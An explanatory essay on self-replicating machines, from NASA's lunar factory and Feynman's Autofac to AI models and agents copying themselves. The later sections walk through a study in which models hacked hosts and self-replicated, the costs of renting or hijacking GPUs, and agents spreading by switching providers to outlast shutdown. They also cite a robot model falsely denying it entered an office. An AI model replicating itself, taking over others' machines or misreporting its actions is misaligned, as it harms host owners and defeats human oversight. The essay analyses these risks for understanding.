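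A more intelligent controller could help by redesigning the factory to use fewer imports. If it raised closure to 99%, each copy would need only 1 ton of imports, and the same shipments would allow 40 copies a year, four times as many as before, though growth would still be linear.

Exponential growth can resume only if the factories start making the last vitamin part themselves, or if imports grow along with the number of factories. Imports could keep up if each factory sold goods and spent the money on chips, but growth would then depend on chip makers expanding just as quickly.

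NASA's growth forecasts left out this problem because they assumed full closure. The report's best-known forecast is that the lunar factory could produce a million tons a year after about ten years. It also assumes that all the existing factories work together on each new copy, so that two of them finish it in half the time. The number of factories then multiplies by about 2.7 each year instead of doubling. With ordinary doubling, the output after ten years is 51,200 tons. At 96% closure, the faster growth would have required more than 49,000 tons of imports by then.

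Space also limits growth. A factory with neighbours on every side has no room for its next copy, and growth slows if only factories on the outer edge can expand. Freitas and Gilbreath think good transport routes through the site would largely solve this, since the inner factories could send materials outward.

Modelling by Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, indicates that within a few decades even tiny computer chips would be too expensive for a growing lunar industry to import. But a complete self-copying factory would be too heavy to launch at the start, so they propose sending, over roughly 20 years, about 12 tons of equipment that cannot copy itself at all.

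Metzger and colleagues propose that the first machines on the Moon would build a second generation cruder than themselves, with technology closer to that of the 1700s. Later generations would gradually improve, using designs and some equipment from Earth. At first the industry would import whole machines, then only boxes of electronics, then only chips. By the fifth generation it would make its own chips. They don't expect every site to make chips, since a single laboratory could supply the whole Moon, much as a few chip plants supply many factories on Earth.

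In their basic scenario, the industry grows to 156 tons of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. In a faster one, launching 41 tons leads to as much as 40,000 tons. They call the assessment very rough, and it excludes the cost of developing the technology and of operating the machines from Earth. Its main contribution is to show that closure can rise over time, so the first machines don't need full closure.

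### What builders have achieved

The NASA team suggested developing a self-copying factory in four phases. In the first, a robot arm assembles a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy has to do the same, which the team called the Fertility Test. In the second, the robot also makes other products. In the third, it gets only metal bars, sheets and ingots and must make its own parts. In the fourth, it gets only soil and ore.

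The laboratory robots that assemble themselves from ready-made modules are still in the first phase. Automation alone doesn't bring a factory to the third phase. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC was preparing to open a plant in which robots would make other robots, with about 100 people supervising. Freitas and Gilbreath called this a giant first step, but noted that the plant could copy itself only when it could make all its own machines and components.

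RepRap, which the engineer Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, is a family of 3D printers that print many of their own plastic parts. People have to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and put the printer together, whereas the laboratory robots do their own assembly, using parts they cannot make. Matthew Moses and Gregory Chirikjian reviewed the field in *Robotic Self-Replication* (2020), concentrating on what it would take to build self-replicating robots from raw materials.

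Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, is trying to shorten the list of vitamin parts. His paper *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* describes 3D printing of motors and electronics, two of the main things a RepRap printer cannot make, as the route to a general-purpose factory that can copy itself. The paper presents this as a prospect, and the technology is still under development.

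Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that lunar materials would be enough for a factory to build a simple nuclear reactor, similar to the early British Magnox type. The NASA team had ruled out nuclear power for one of its designs as too heavy and too difficult to copy. Ellery's paper is mainly about what traces alien probes might have left behind, and its case for the reactor is a feasibility argument.

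Ellery considers self-replicating machines a near-term possibility. But *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) says that nobody can know how long such a factory will take to build, and that building it may require the resources of a civilization spread across the solar system. Estimates can differ this much partly because no one has a complete parts list to test them against.

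### A machine shop in a shed

The engineer Carl Feynman, in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, proposes something much smaller than a lunar factory. His "Autofac" is a metal shed about a metre on each side that weighs 50 kilograms. It contains a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall, a milling machine, a lathe, a tool grinder and an oven for hardening steel. It also has equipment for making wire, sheet metal, screws, ball bearings and motor windings. The machines are about a fifth of normal size.

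Someone loads 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other supplies through a door at one end of the Autofac, a factory in a shed. The Autofac builds a second shed against its other end and spends about a month filling it with machinery. The second shed is then a working Autofac. The process leaves a can of scrap and used lubricant as waste.

Feynman estimates the copying time from the price of machine tools. He takes the cost of the machines in an ordinary shop, subtracts the cost of the steel, and treats the rest as labour. This comes to about a year's work for one machinist. He asked a professional machinist, who agreed. He then adjusts the estimate in three ways.

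- Machines at a fifth of the size finish their work about five times as fast.
- The robot doesn't need sleep or time off, which makes it four times as fast again.
- It is clumsier than a person, so he doubles the time.

The result is 1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2, or a tenth of a year, which is about five weeks. Counting all non-steel costs as labour probably makes the estimate too long, because some of that money pays for marketing and profit, but Feynman says it could be too short if he has forgotten an important machine. The factor of two for clumsiness is a guess, and if the robot were ten times slower than a person instead, copying would take half a year.

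By weight, he expects an Autofac's supplies to be 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including copper wire, insulation, grinding wheels and all the electronics. He takes these shares from the American economy as a whole. A large group of Autofacs could build its own windmills and steel mill, with one mill serving about 15,000 of them. People would then need to supply only a "starter pack" of about one kilogram for each new machine, which seems to cover just the 2%. Lubricant and cutting fluid would add three or four kilograms, unless the Autofacs could make those too.

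Feynman imagines placing one Autofac on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. At five weeks per copy, there would be about a thousand after a year and a billion after three. They would need a billion starter packs, or a million tons of parts. Half of the packs would have to arrive in the last five weeks, because the final doubling adds half a billion machines. If the world's electronics makers could produce only ten million packs a week, the number of Autofacs could grow by no more than ten million a week.

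The starter pack also leaves out the computers that control the Autofacs. Most of the software runs in a distant data centre, and somebody has to keep adding computers there as the number of machines grows.

Readers who commented on Feynman's proposal raised similar doubts. One thought he had greatly underestimated the effort that goes into the starter pack, and suggested comparing parts by price or by the number of workers needed to make them, instead of by weight. Feynman agreed that the vitamin parts are worth far more per kilogram than the steel. A machine can make 98% of itself by weight and still depend on others for most of the difficult work.

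The same reader thought that an Autofac with imported electronics was already technically possible, and had been for decades if a person operated it remotely. The reader saw cost as the real obstacle, because ordinary factories could make the same goods more cheaply. Another commenter noted that replacing modern carbide cutting tools with hardened steel ones shortens the list of imports but makes the work less efficient, and the savings from automation would have to make up for that.

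### The economy as a self-copying factory

Large industrial systems already come close to making everything they use. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, took in ore, coal and rubber from the company's own mines, coalfields and plantations and turned out finished cars. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly 100% closure in making and assembling car parts. But to copy itself, the complex would also have needed to make its own blast furnaces, presses and railway, and the machines that made those.

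American factories together do make such things, but they are now weaker proof that full closure is possible. As another commenter on Feynman's proposal pointed out, the United States relies on Taiwan and China for much of its electronics. The world economy is a safer example because it has no outside suppliers.

The objection that an economy includes people affects what a self-copying system must make, as well as who is in charge of it. Workers carry, fit and repair things by hand, and they need food, housing and medical care, so a system that relies on them has to include farms, houses and hospitals. If robots do the work instead, the system doesn't need those, but it has to make more motors, sensors and chips.

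Freitas and Merkle say that a system that relies on human workers would not have to depend on human reproduction if medicine could stop ageing, because a fixed group of people could then keep an economy going forever. The system would still need those people.

A technological system probably doesn't need to be as large as the whole economy to reproduce itself physically, although Feynman calls the economy the smallest system that can. As a commenter observed, an economy identical to ours except that nobody made pianos could reproduce itself just as well, and the same goes for most luxuries and duplicate product lines. Freitas and Zachary wrote in 1981 that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown, and it is still unknown because there is no working example to measure.

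## How much judgement does running a self-copying factory take?

To copy itself, a factory that can make all its own parts also needs something to decide what each machine does next and deal with whatever goes wrong. In ordinary factories, people do this. Freitas and Zachary describe an automated Ingersoll-Rand system in which one computer ran six machine tools and could have 16 kinds of part in production at once. It still needed three operators and a supervisor on each 12-hour shift, compared with about 30 operators for the same output by hand. A Japanese government study in the 1970s aimed to replace about 750 workers with a crew of ten.

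Ten people is a small crew for one factory. But if the factories double in number every year, the crew becomes one more vitamin part, something each factory needs but can't make. A thousand factories would need 10,000 people, and 20,000 a year later. Which jobs still need a person at all, however few, therefore matters most for self-replication.

### The jobs, one at a time

Mining on the Moon would be mostly repetition. The NASA team planned to map the landing site from orbit, to a resolution of one metre, before the seed arrived. Robots could then dig, haul and dump on a fixed program, using the radio beacons to stay on course. Robots on Earth already do similar work. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment for the research group Epoch AI, found that robots reliably carry goods around warehouses and inspect remote infrastructure. Mining gets difficult when a robot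 tips over or gets stuck. NASA's mining robots could tow one another, but something would have to work out where to attach the tow and which way to pull.

Refining depends on sensors that measure temperature, pressure and acidity, and on controllers that adjust the valves to keep all three within limits. This feedback works as long as the soil stays roughly the same and the pipes hold. If hydrofluoric acid leaks, the factory has to find the source, shut off that part of the plant and decide which equipment is still safe to use.

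In machining, software already turns the design of a part into a sequence of tool movements, and sensors can detect a worn or broken cutter. Most of the remaining work is manual, such as clamping the metal in place, changing the cutting tips and pulling out wiry tangles of shavings. One commenter on Feynman's proposal for a factory in a shed had worked at a company that spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its production. Its machining cells often ran untouched for six hours or more, but they still needed people.

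Assembly is harder, because parts have to fit and small errors in position add up. A fixed program can weld the same joint on thousands of identical car frames, but Rivière and Denain put furniture assembly at the "early research stage" in February 2026. In the best demonstration they found, the robot positioned one type of plank and a person drove all the screws. They rated robots somewhat higher at plugging in cables inside a computer case, and reported that the battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability for humanoid robots that plug connectors into battery packs.

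Putting things together also seems harder for robots than taking them apart. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives that model's success rate as 92% for unscrewing a light bulb and 36% for screwing one in.

Much of inspection is simple comparison. A measuring machine checks a part against its design and rejects it if the error is too large. A self-copying factory also has to stop errors from growing over the generations, since a slightly inaccurate lathe tends to make a slightly worse one. Machinists solved this problem between about 1750 and 1840 with methods for making precise tools from less precise ones, and the factory would have to apply those methods in every generation. Cameras can now catch some mistakes as they happen. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that checks raw video for failures during a task,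 where earlier versions relied on still images.

Repair is the most open-ended job, because the cause of a breakdown may be unknown. Designers can make it simpler by having robots replace a whole module when any part of it fails. The robots then have to do assembly rather than diagnosis, but the factory needs more spare parts. Replacing the module doesn't help if the new one has the same fault, which could happen if a bad batch of steel went into hundreds of modules.

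Planning is fairly easy on a normal day. The factory is copying a finished design, so it doesn't have to invent anything, and ordinary scheduling software can put thousands of tasks in order. The NASA team also included a warehouse of finished parts, so that a short stoppage in one area wouldn't halt the rest. The factory needs judgement when a stoppage outlasts the stock of parts and the schedule no longer works.

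### What the NASA study assumed

The NASA team wanted the seed's computers to set up and run the factory with no people present. A central computer would command a computer in each sector, which would command the machines below it. The central computer would handle scheduling, maintenance and inspection, and would have to respond instantly to emergencies. Freitas and Zachary estimated that the seed needed about 272 gigabits of memory, or 34 gigabytes, which they considered achievable with existing or foreseeable technology. They were right about the memory, and many phones now have more. But we can't infer from their estimate whether anyone could write software that would cope with the emergencies.

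Freitas and Zachary concentrated on full autonomy because it was the harder technical problem, but also described three less demanding versions. In one, workers on Earth operate the machines remotely. In another, the computer on the Moon does the routine work and people supervise. In the third, people live in the factory and help it reproduce.

Remote control from Earth is practical for slow work on the Moon. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back, so an operator could guide a slow-moving digger but couldn't react in time to catch a slipping part. Tasks that need faster reactions would have to be controlled by feedback on the Moon itself.

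Freitas and Merkle would still call a remotely controlled factory self-replicating if it produced all its own structure. But its copying isn't autonomous, because it stops when the operators stop working.

If remote control is enough, engineers could build a self-copying factory without building machines that can exercise judgement. But the factory could grow only as fast as its owners could recruit and train operators, and the owners could stop it by cutting the radio link.

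### Can software replace the machinist?

Feynman thinks engineers can now put a machinist's intelligence into electronics. His design divides the work among several systems. A calculator handles arithmetic, planning software keeps the task list, and manufacturing software controls the tools' exact movements. The AI model picks the next task and tries it. If the task fails, the model adds a new one to fix the problem. It also clamps the parts and watches for trouble.

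Anthropic's findings support dividing the work like this. Language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained beforehand. *Robot-Use Agents* also points to the long delays between a language model's commands, which matter less if faster software handles each movement.

Feynman suggests that the robot could learn the skill from books on metalworking, videos of machinists at work, and people who operate it remotely while describing what they are thinking. Robot companies already use a simpler form of the last method. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's creator explains that a person guides a robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings. He had expected that turning a key would require a sense of touch,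 but robots learned it from video alone. Much of such a robot's apparent operating intelligence is design intelligence copied from the people who did the demonstrations.

Newer models depend less on this kind of training. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose language models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

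The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at the task closest to factory work, fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor belt. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Factories also contain things that bend in ways that are hard to predict, such as cables, hoses and tangled shavings, though loose cloth is an extreme case.

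The best recent evidence from a real factory comes from Google DeepMind. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's most capable model for turning camera images and instructions into robot movements. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the production line needed. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands while another AI model kept track of the job.

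The journalist 宋 (2026) reports a 96% success rate in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said its performance improved markedly after a few weeks of extra training and fell only slightly on the real production line. The companies haven't disclosed how many attempts they counted, how long the trial lasted or how fast the robot worked.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 improved unevenly on other tasks. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), its success rate rose from 0 to 93% at closing a toolbox lid and from 0 to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

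### What a 96% success rate means for a factory

The lunar factory has about a million parts and must copy itself within a year. If a robot has to handle each part once, even a low failure rate would cause frequent problems.

| Success rate per part | Failures in a year | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 40,000 | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 10,000 | 53 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 9 hours |
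| 99.99% | 100 | 4 days |

Most failures wouldn't take much intelligence to fix. If the robot notices that it has dropped a bracket, it can try again. If second attempts succeed 96% of the time, the 40,000 failures fall to 1,600, or about four a day. This assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first. But if the bracket were bent or the bin were jammed, the robot would keep failing until something changed its approach.

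Feynman proposes that the machine refer such problems to a person. He recognizes that help per machine would have to fall as fast as the number of machines grew. Suppose 1,000 people can each answer 50 questions a day. That allows 50 questions a day for each of 1,000 Autofacs, but only one about every 55 years for each of a billion.

He proposes sharing every answer with all the machines, so that no question has to be answered twice. That would help a lot if most problems are repeats, though he isn't sure how to update the AI model while it is running. Nobody knows how quickly a growing population of factories would run out of new problems.

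Asking for help also requires the machine to understand what has happened and report it accurately. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude models which behaved well in written scenarios often misread their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. In 62 of 100 simulations, one model denied entering a private office even though it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed these scenarios to bring out failures, so the rate isn't typical. But in a factory, a false report that a weld was sound could let the fault spread to every later copy.

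These shortcomings may not last long. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tasks. In three months, the share of tasks on which the best system succeeded at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%, after rising only eight percentage points in the whole previous year. Playground notes that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. An 80% success rate would be far too low for an unattended factory, so this measure can rise a long way before machines can work without people.

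For now, Feynman's claim holds for much of a machinist's knowledge but only some of the physical work. AI models can read a drawing, plan the work and suggest why a cut has gone wrong. They cannot yet reliably do all the handwork for a month, and no one has shown a robot machine shop that runs itself long enough to build another.

### Trading intelligence for order

Factory designers can reduce the need for judgement by making the surroundings more orderly. If every screw is one of four sizes and sits upright in its own slot, an arm on a fixed program can pick it up without a camera. If the screws are loose in a bin, the arm needs a camera to find them. If they are mixed with other parts, and some are damaged, the control system also has to identify each part and decide whether to use it.

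Warehouse robots benefit from this kind of order. Rivière and Denain found that these robots can pick thousands of kinds of object with over 99% reliability, because the work is simple and companies can design the surroundings around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan robot, for example, works in an area without people, barely moves, and calls for help in the rare cases where it can't handle an item. People still tend to be needed at the edge of the orderly area. Another robot, for instance, unloads boxes from containers by itself, but an employee has to bring it to the right place.

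Good information can also reduce how much reasoning a robot needs. In the RoboColiseum simulation tests of October 2026, described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, researchers removed the signal that told a model how far the robot's movements differed from its commands. Success fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. In another test, a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it badly. When the researchers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot without trouble. A factory designer could supply thousands of such hints in advance.

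But a fixed set of responses works poorly when the surroundings vary. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. When the model controlled the robot from camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on a difficult object-selection test, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, using text descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier test. Losing the images may explain some of that gap. Still, the result is a reason for caution about designs like von Tiesenhausen's, which match each event to a standard response.

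Camera control with GPT-6 Astra cost about $5 per attempt. If each of the lunar factory's million parts needed one attempt, the AI model alone would cost about $5 million per copy of the factory, though prices are falling quickly. A factory that relies on a large AI model also needs computers and electricity to run it.

Creating order also takes work, and a self-copying factory has to repeat that work for every copy. In the NASA design, paving robots and radio beacons make up 13 of the seed's 100 tons. They make rough ground orderly enough for the other robots, and the paving takes a year. The Mercedes-Benz robot does the same job on a smaller scale, using AI to sort jumbled brackets into a fixed order so that the next step on the line can be simpler.

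Feynman also considers using the order people have already created in existing factories. A company could put humanoid robots into these factories and gradually replace the workers who build the robots. It wouldn't have to design a new kind of factory, but the humanoids would need more judgement than a robot arm in a purpose-built cell, because they would have to cope with buildings, tools and routines made for people.

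### Spacecraft that copy themselves

The trade-off between order and intelligence helps explain a disagreement about self-replicating spacecraft. Some people accept that a lunar factory might run without general intelligence, but think that a machine spreading through the galaxy could not, because it would meet conditions nobody had planned for. They define general intelligence as the ability to adapt to any situation. Their opponents reply that bacteria and plants spread very well without general intelligence, so it might improve a spacecraft's performance but isn't necessary.

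The two sides have different ranges of environments in mind. No bacterium or plant can live everywhere. A cactus survives drought but dies in a swamp, and the natural parent of the minimal cell does well in nasal passages and almost nowhere else. Life as a whole occupies a wide range of environments because it consists of millions of species, each suited to a narrow range. The examples show that a replicator can spread widely without intelligence if enough suitable places exist, but not that a single design could reproduce wherever it landed.

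A spacecraft could likewise stick to one kind of target, such as dry, rocky bodies with plenty of sunlight and soil like the Moon's. With a fairly simple program, it could measure each candidate and fly past the unsuitable ones. NASA's factory wouldn't work on an icy moon, because its chemical plant needs particular minerals, but the spacecraft could avoid that problem by never landing on one.

Large numbers can also make up for poor judgement. Suppose each factory sends out ten seeds, and one in five reaches a place where its fixed program works. Each factory then leaves two successors on average, and the population grows. If only one seed in twenty succeeds, each factory leaves half a successor on average, and the line dies out. Plants can lose most of their seeds and still reproduce because each seed takes very little energy and material to make. Losing a 100-ton seed that takes a year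 to build is a much greater setback, so choosing a good landing site matters more for a spacecraft than for a dandelion seed.

In a study before the NASA one, Freitas argued that a 433-ton seed could replicate on an interstellar mission, which he and Zachary considered far more demanding than a lunar factory. A spacecraft at the nearest star would wait more than eight years for Earth to answer a question, so it would have to make any necessary judgements itself.

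Those who think general intelligence is unnecessary sometimes add that error-checking could stop the spacecraft from evolving. That would make the spacecraft more predictable, but it weakens the comparison with bacteria. Bacteria can't reason, and they adapt to new conditions largely by evolving. A spacecraft that could neither reason nor evolve could reproduce only under conditions that its designers had allowed for.

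## What does an AI model need in order to copy itself?

The first step in self-replication is easier for an AI model than for a lunar factory, because the model is a file that a computer can copy exactly. The factory has to turn soil into about a million accurate parts to copy itself.

A model's weights are used in two ways, like the tape in von Neumann's machine. Software reads them and calculates with them to run the model, while a file-transfer program copies them without interpreting them. The model therefore doesn't have to understand its weights to copy them, and even its developers understand them only in part.

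### What a running copy consists of

A model's weights do nothing by themselves. To act as an agent, carrying out a task step by step, a model also needs a *scaffold*, the ordinary software that supplies tools, memory and instructions. The weights and scaffold both need a *host*, a computer to run on.

| What a copy needs | Can the model make it? | How else can it get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | It can copy them, but training new ones takes far more computing | Download them, if the model is open-weight (anyone may download and run it) |
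| Scaffold | Yes, if it writes code well | Download one for free |
| Instructions and memory | Yes, they are mostly text | From the person who started it |
| A host with enough memory | No | Rent it, receive it or steal it |
| Electricity and network access | No | They come with the host |
| Money | It can try to earn some | From a sponsor |

An AI model supplies none of the matter or energy needed to copy itself, so its matter closure and energy closure are both zero. Its information closure can be nearly complete if each copy carries the weights, the scaffold and the instructions. A computer virus is in the same position, but it can run on a much less powerful host.

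Only the chip industry can make the host's processors, so they are vitamin parts for a model just as they are for a factory. But a factory has to wait for chips to arrive and then build them into something, whereas a model can rent chips by the hour that somebody has already installed, powered and connected. The model's growth is still limited, as the factory's is, because there can never be more running copies than the hosts can hold.

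### One turn of the cycle

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on most of this cycle in purpose-built networks. The experiments help show which steps need skill and which need resources.

1. *Get the weights.* For an open-weight model, this takes a download and some disk space. For a closed model it may be the hardest step, because the company guards the file and the model normally has no access to it. When the researchers tested Claude and GPT models, they had them copy the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, instead of their own.
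2. *Find a host.* The copy needs a machine with suitable GPUs, the chips on which most large AI models run. It also needs either the money to rent the machine or a way to break in. The researchers gave each agent the address of its target. They think that finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.
3. *Move the files.* Standard tools do this, so the main requirements are time, disk space and a fast connection.
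4. *Start the model.* The agent has to install the right software, fit it to the host's chips and check that the new copy answers. This is ordinary system administration, but it gives plenty of chances to fail. Models took control of the target machine more often than they got a working copy running on it. Many of the later failures came from transfers that timed out, or from agents that had filled up the limited amount of text they can work with at once.
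5. *Keep it running.* Rent falls due, programs crash, and the owner of the machine may notice. The copy needs a steady supply of money or stolen capacity, and it has to work reliably for weeks.
6. *Repeat.* The new copy needs the original instructions as well as the weights, or it will sit idle. It also needs another host.

Each copy took between 30 and 60 minutes. If every copy made another each hour, there would be 2<sup>20</sup>, or just over a million, after 20 hours. If each needed its own GPU at $1.50 an hour, renting them would cost about $1.6 million an hour. A population growing at that rate would run out of hosts or money within a day, so copying in ten minutes instead of an hour would only make it reach that limit sooner.

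### How much has to move

Self-copying software falls into three kinds, according to what it carries. Ordinary malware, such as the Slammer worm, carries fixed instructions and no intelligence. A self-hosting model carries its own weights. An agent can instead copy only its instructions and memory, and send its requests to a model that a company runs elsewhere.

Transfer time is file size in bits divided by connection speed. A 14-gigabyte model is 112 billion bits, so transferring it at 100 megabits a second, a reasonable home connection, takes about 19 minutes.

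| What moves | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second | What it needs at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Slammer worm | 376 bytes | 0.03 milliseconds | A machine with the right flaw |
| An agent's instructions and memory | 50 kilobytes | 4 milliseconds | A small server, and access to a model elsewhere |
| A small model | 14 gigabytes | 19 minutes | One GPU with more than 14 gigabytes of memory |
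| The largest model that Air and colleagues' agents copied | 119 gigabytes | 2 hours 39 minutes | Two H100 GPUs |
| A very large model | 1.5 terabytes | 33 hours | A server with eight B300 GPUs |

To run at a useful speed, a model generally needs its weights to fit in the GPUs' memory, with some room left for intermediate results. Seven billion weights at 16 bits each take up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card. An H100, a common data-centre chip made by Nvidia, has 80 gigabytes, so the 119-gigabyte model needs two.

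The bottom row is no longer hypothetical. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which would take nearly 35 hours at the same speed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's page on a Dell website, lists a server with Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible. Eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. Just holding the weights would take 20 H100s, with almost no memory left to run the model.

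A data centre can move files much faster than a home can. At 10 gigabits a second, it can transfer 1.5 terabytes in 20 minutes. Sometimes the new host can also download the weights from a public site instead of getting them from the first host. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent had the new host download them from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, although nobody had suggested this.

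Outside experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would attract attention. Air and colleagues point out that such transfers are routine wherever people work with AI. Both are probably right about different networks. A 119-gigabyte transfer would stand out on a hospital's office network, but that network is unlikely to contain a pair of H100s. Most networks with the hardware to run a large model also receive large models routinely.

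### Earning the rent

A copy that doesn't steal its host has to pay for it, or find someone who will. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, examine whether an AI agent could support itself indefinitely. Their break-even condition is that expected revenue over some period, such as a week, must at least equal the agent's costs over the same period:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*<sub>inf</sub> + *C*<sub>tool</sub> + *C*<sub>cloud</sub> + *C*<sub>tx</sub> + *C*<sub>retry</sub>

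The terms on the right are the cost of running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, payment fees, and work wasted on failed attempts. For a copy that runs its own weights, GPU rental will likely be most of the cost.

That rent varies widely with the size of the model. Air and colleagues put the rent for a single A100, an older Nvidia chip that can run the smaller models they tested, at $1 to $2 an hour. Specialist cloud companies were renting out H100s for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, when the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 an hour for a B300 in late November. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists a server with eight B300s at $112.32 an hour in *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*.

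| Host | Rent per hour | Earnings needed per week to cover the rent |
|---|---|---|
| One A100 | $1–2 | $168–336 |
| Two H100s | about $5.50 | about $920 |
| Eight B300s | $87–112 | $14,600–18,900 |

There is little good evidence on what agents can earn. Qu and colleagues cite an agent whose builder said that it had published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. That is about $1.19 an hour, which is enough to rent an A100 at the bottom of the price range but little more than 1% of the rent on eight B300s.

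*79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, a blog post by samiopenlife, describes a less successful agent and is written as the agent's own account. The agent cost $30 a day to run, and over 79 days it earned about 2% of what it spent. One platform suspended its account, another rejected all its bids, and by day 40 every source of income had failed. Both cases are anecdotes, and neither has been independently confirmed.

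Trading looks like an easier way for software to make money, since it needs no customers. *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trading agents' decisions earned more than they cost to produce. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed by choosing poor assets, and GLM-4.7 by buying and selling at the wrong times. More capital only magnified the effect of good or bad timing, so a sponsor's money couldn't rescue an agent that traded badly.

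A replicator has to earn more than it spends, because it must also save up for the next copy. Suppose a copy rents an A100 for $1.50 an hour, earns $2 an hour, and sets aside a week's rent before it starts a successor. It saves $12 a day towards the $252 it needs, which takes three weeks. If it earns $3 an hour, it saves $36 a day and needs only one week. Raising earnings by half makes copying three times as fast. A more capable model therefore has a real advantage, at least until its copies start competing for the same customers. A thousand agents that all publish blog posts, for example, are unlikely to make $200 a week each.

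Money doesn't guarantee a host either. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand rental capacity was sold out for every type of GPU in early 2026. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose by almost 40% in five months, from $1.70 to $2.35. Qu and colleagues add that even an agent with plenty of money stops if the hosting company shuts down the agent's only server or closes the agent's account. To survive that, it would have to start new copies faster than people removed them.

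A model can avoid paying rent for a computer by hijacking one. To do that, it needs either the skill to break in or a security flaw that somebody else has found, and its copy lasts only until the owner notices.

### Agents that copy only their instructions

OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model operate a computer for its user, became very popular in early 2026. Writers on AI safety soon argued that agents like this could spread with far less skill than a self-hosting model would need. They called them "personality self-replicators" because the agents would spread by copying their character and memory.

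One OpenClaw agent differs from another only in a few text files of about 50 kilobytes. Anyone can download the scaffold, and the model stays on a company's servers. To create a successor, an agent would need to get a small server, possibly a free one, install the scaffold and add its own files. AI models can already do this kind of server setup, so this form of replication could appear well before a frontier model steals its own weights and runs them elsewhere.

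Such agents could also evolve, because an agent can rewrite its own files, on purpose or by mistake, and versions that spread better would become more common. Proponents of the argument expect harms like those of computer viruses, such as scams, spam and wasted computing, and don't think the agents are likely to threaten humanity's survival.

This agent has low closure because it carries very little of what it needs. Its 50 kilobytes are one 30-millionth the size of a 1.5-terabyte model. It leaves its control system in its surroundings, as Zuse was willing to do with a self-replicating machine, but somebody else owns this agent's control system and can take it away.

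The main objection to the argument is that every step the agent takes requires a request, through an account, to the company that runs the model. If the company closes the account, the agent's files remain but the agent stops running. In early 2026, only a few companies had models that could keep an agent on track through a long task, so they were well placed to stop an outbreak.

Anthropic has shown that a provider can restrict agent tools quickly. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that in April the company stopped Claude subscriptions from powering outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, and users spent the weekend scrambling to adjust. They could still pay by use. Anthropic let subscribers use the tools again in May, with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). But this was a dispute about costs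 with paying customers who had little reason to hide, and an agent that passed for an ordinary customer would be much harder to find.

An agent can also change providers. In *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, an analyst at the research firm Forrester describes redirecting an agent's requests from Claude to Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model, to save money. Costs fell by a factor of about 20. A person made this switch, but a capable agent could make the same small change if it had an account with the new provider.

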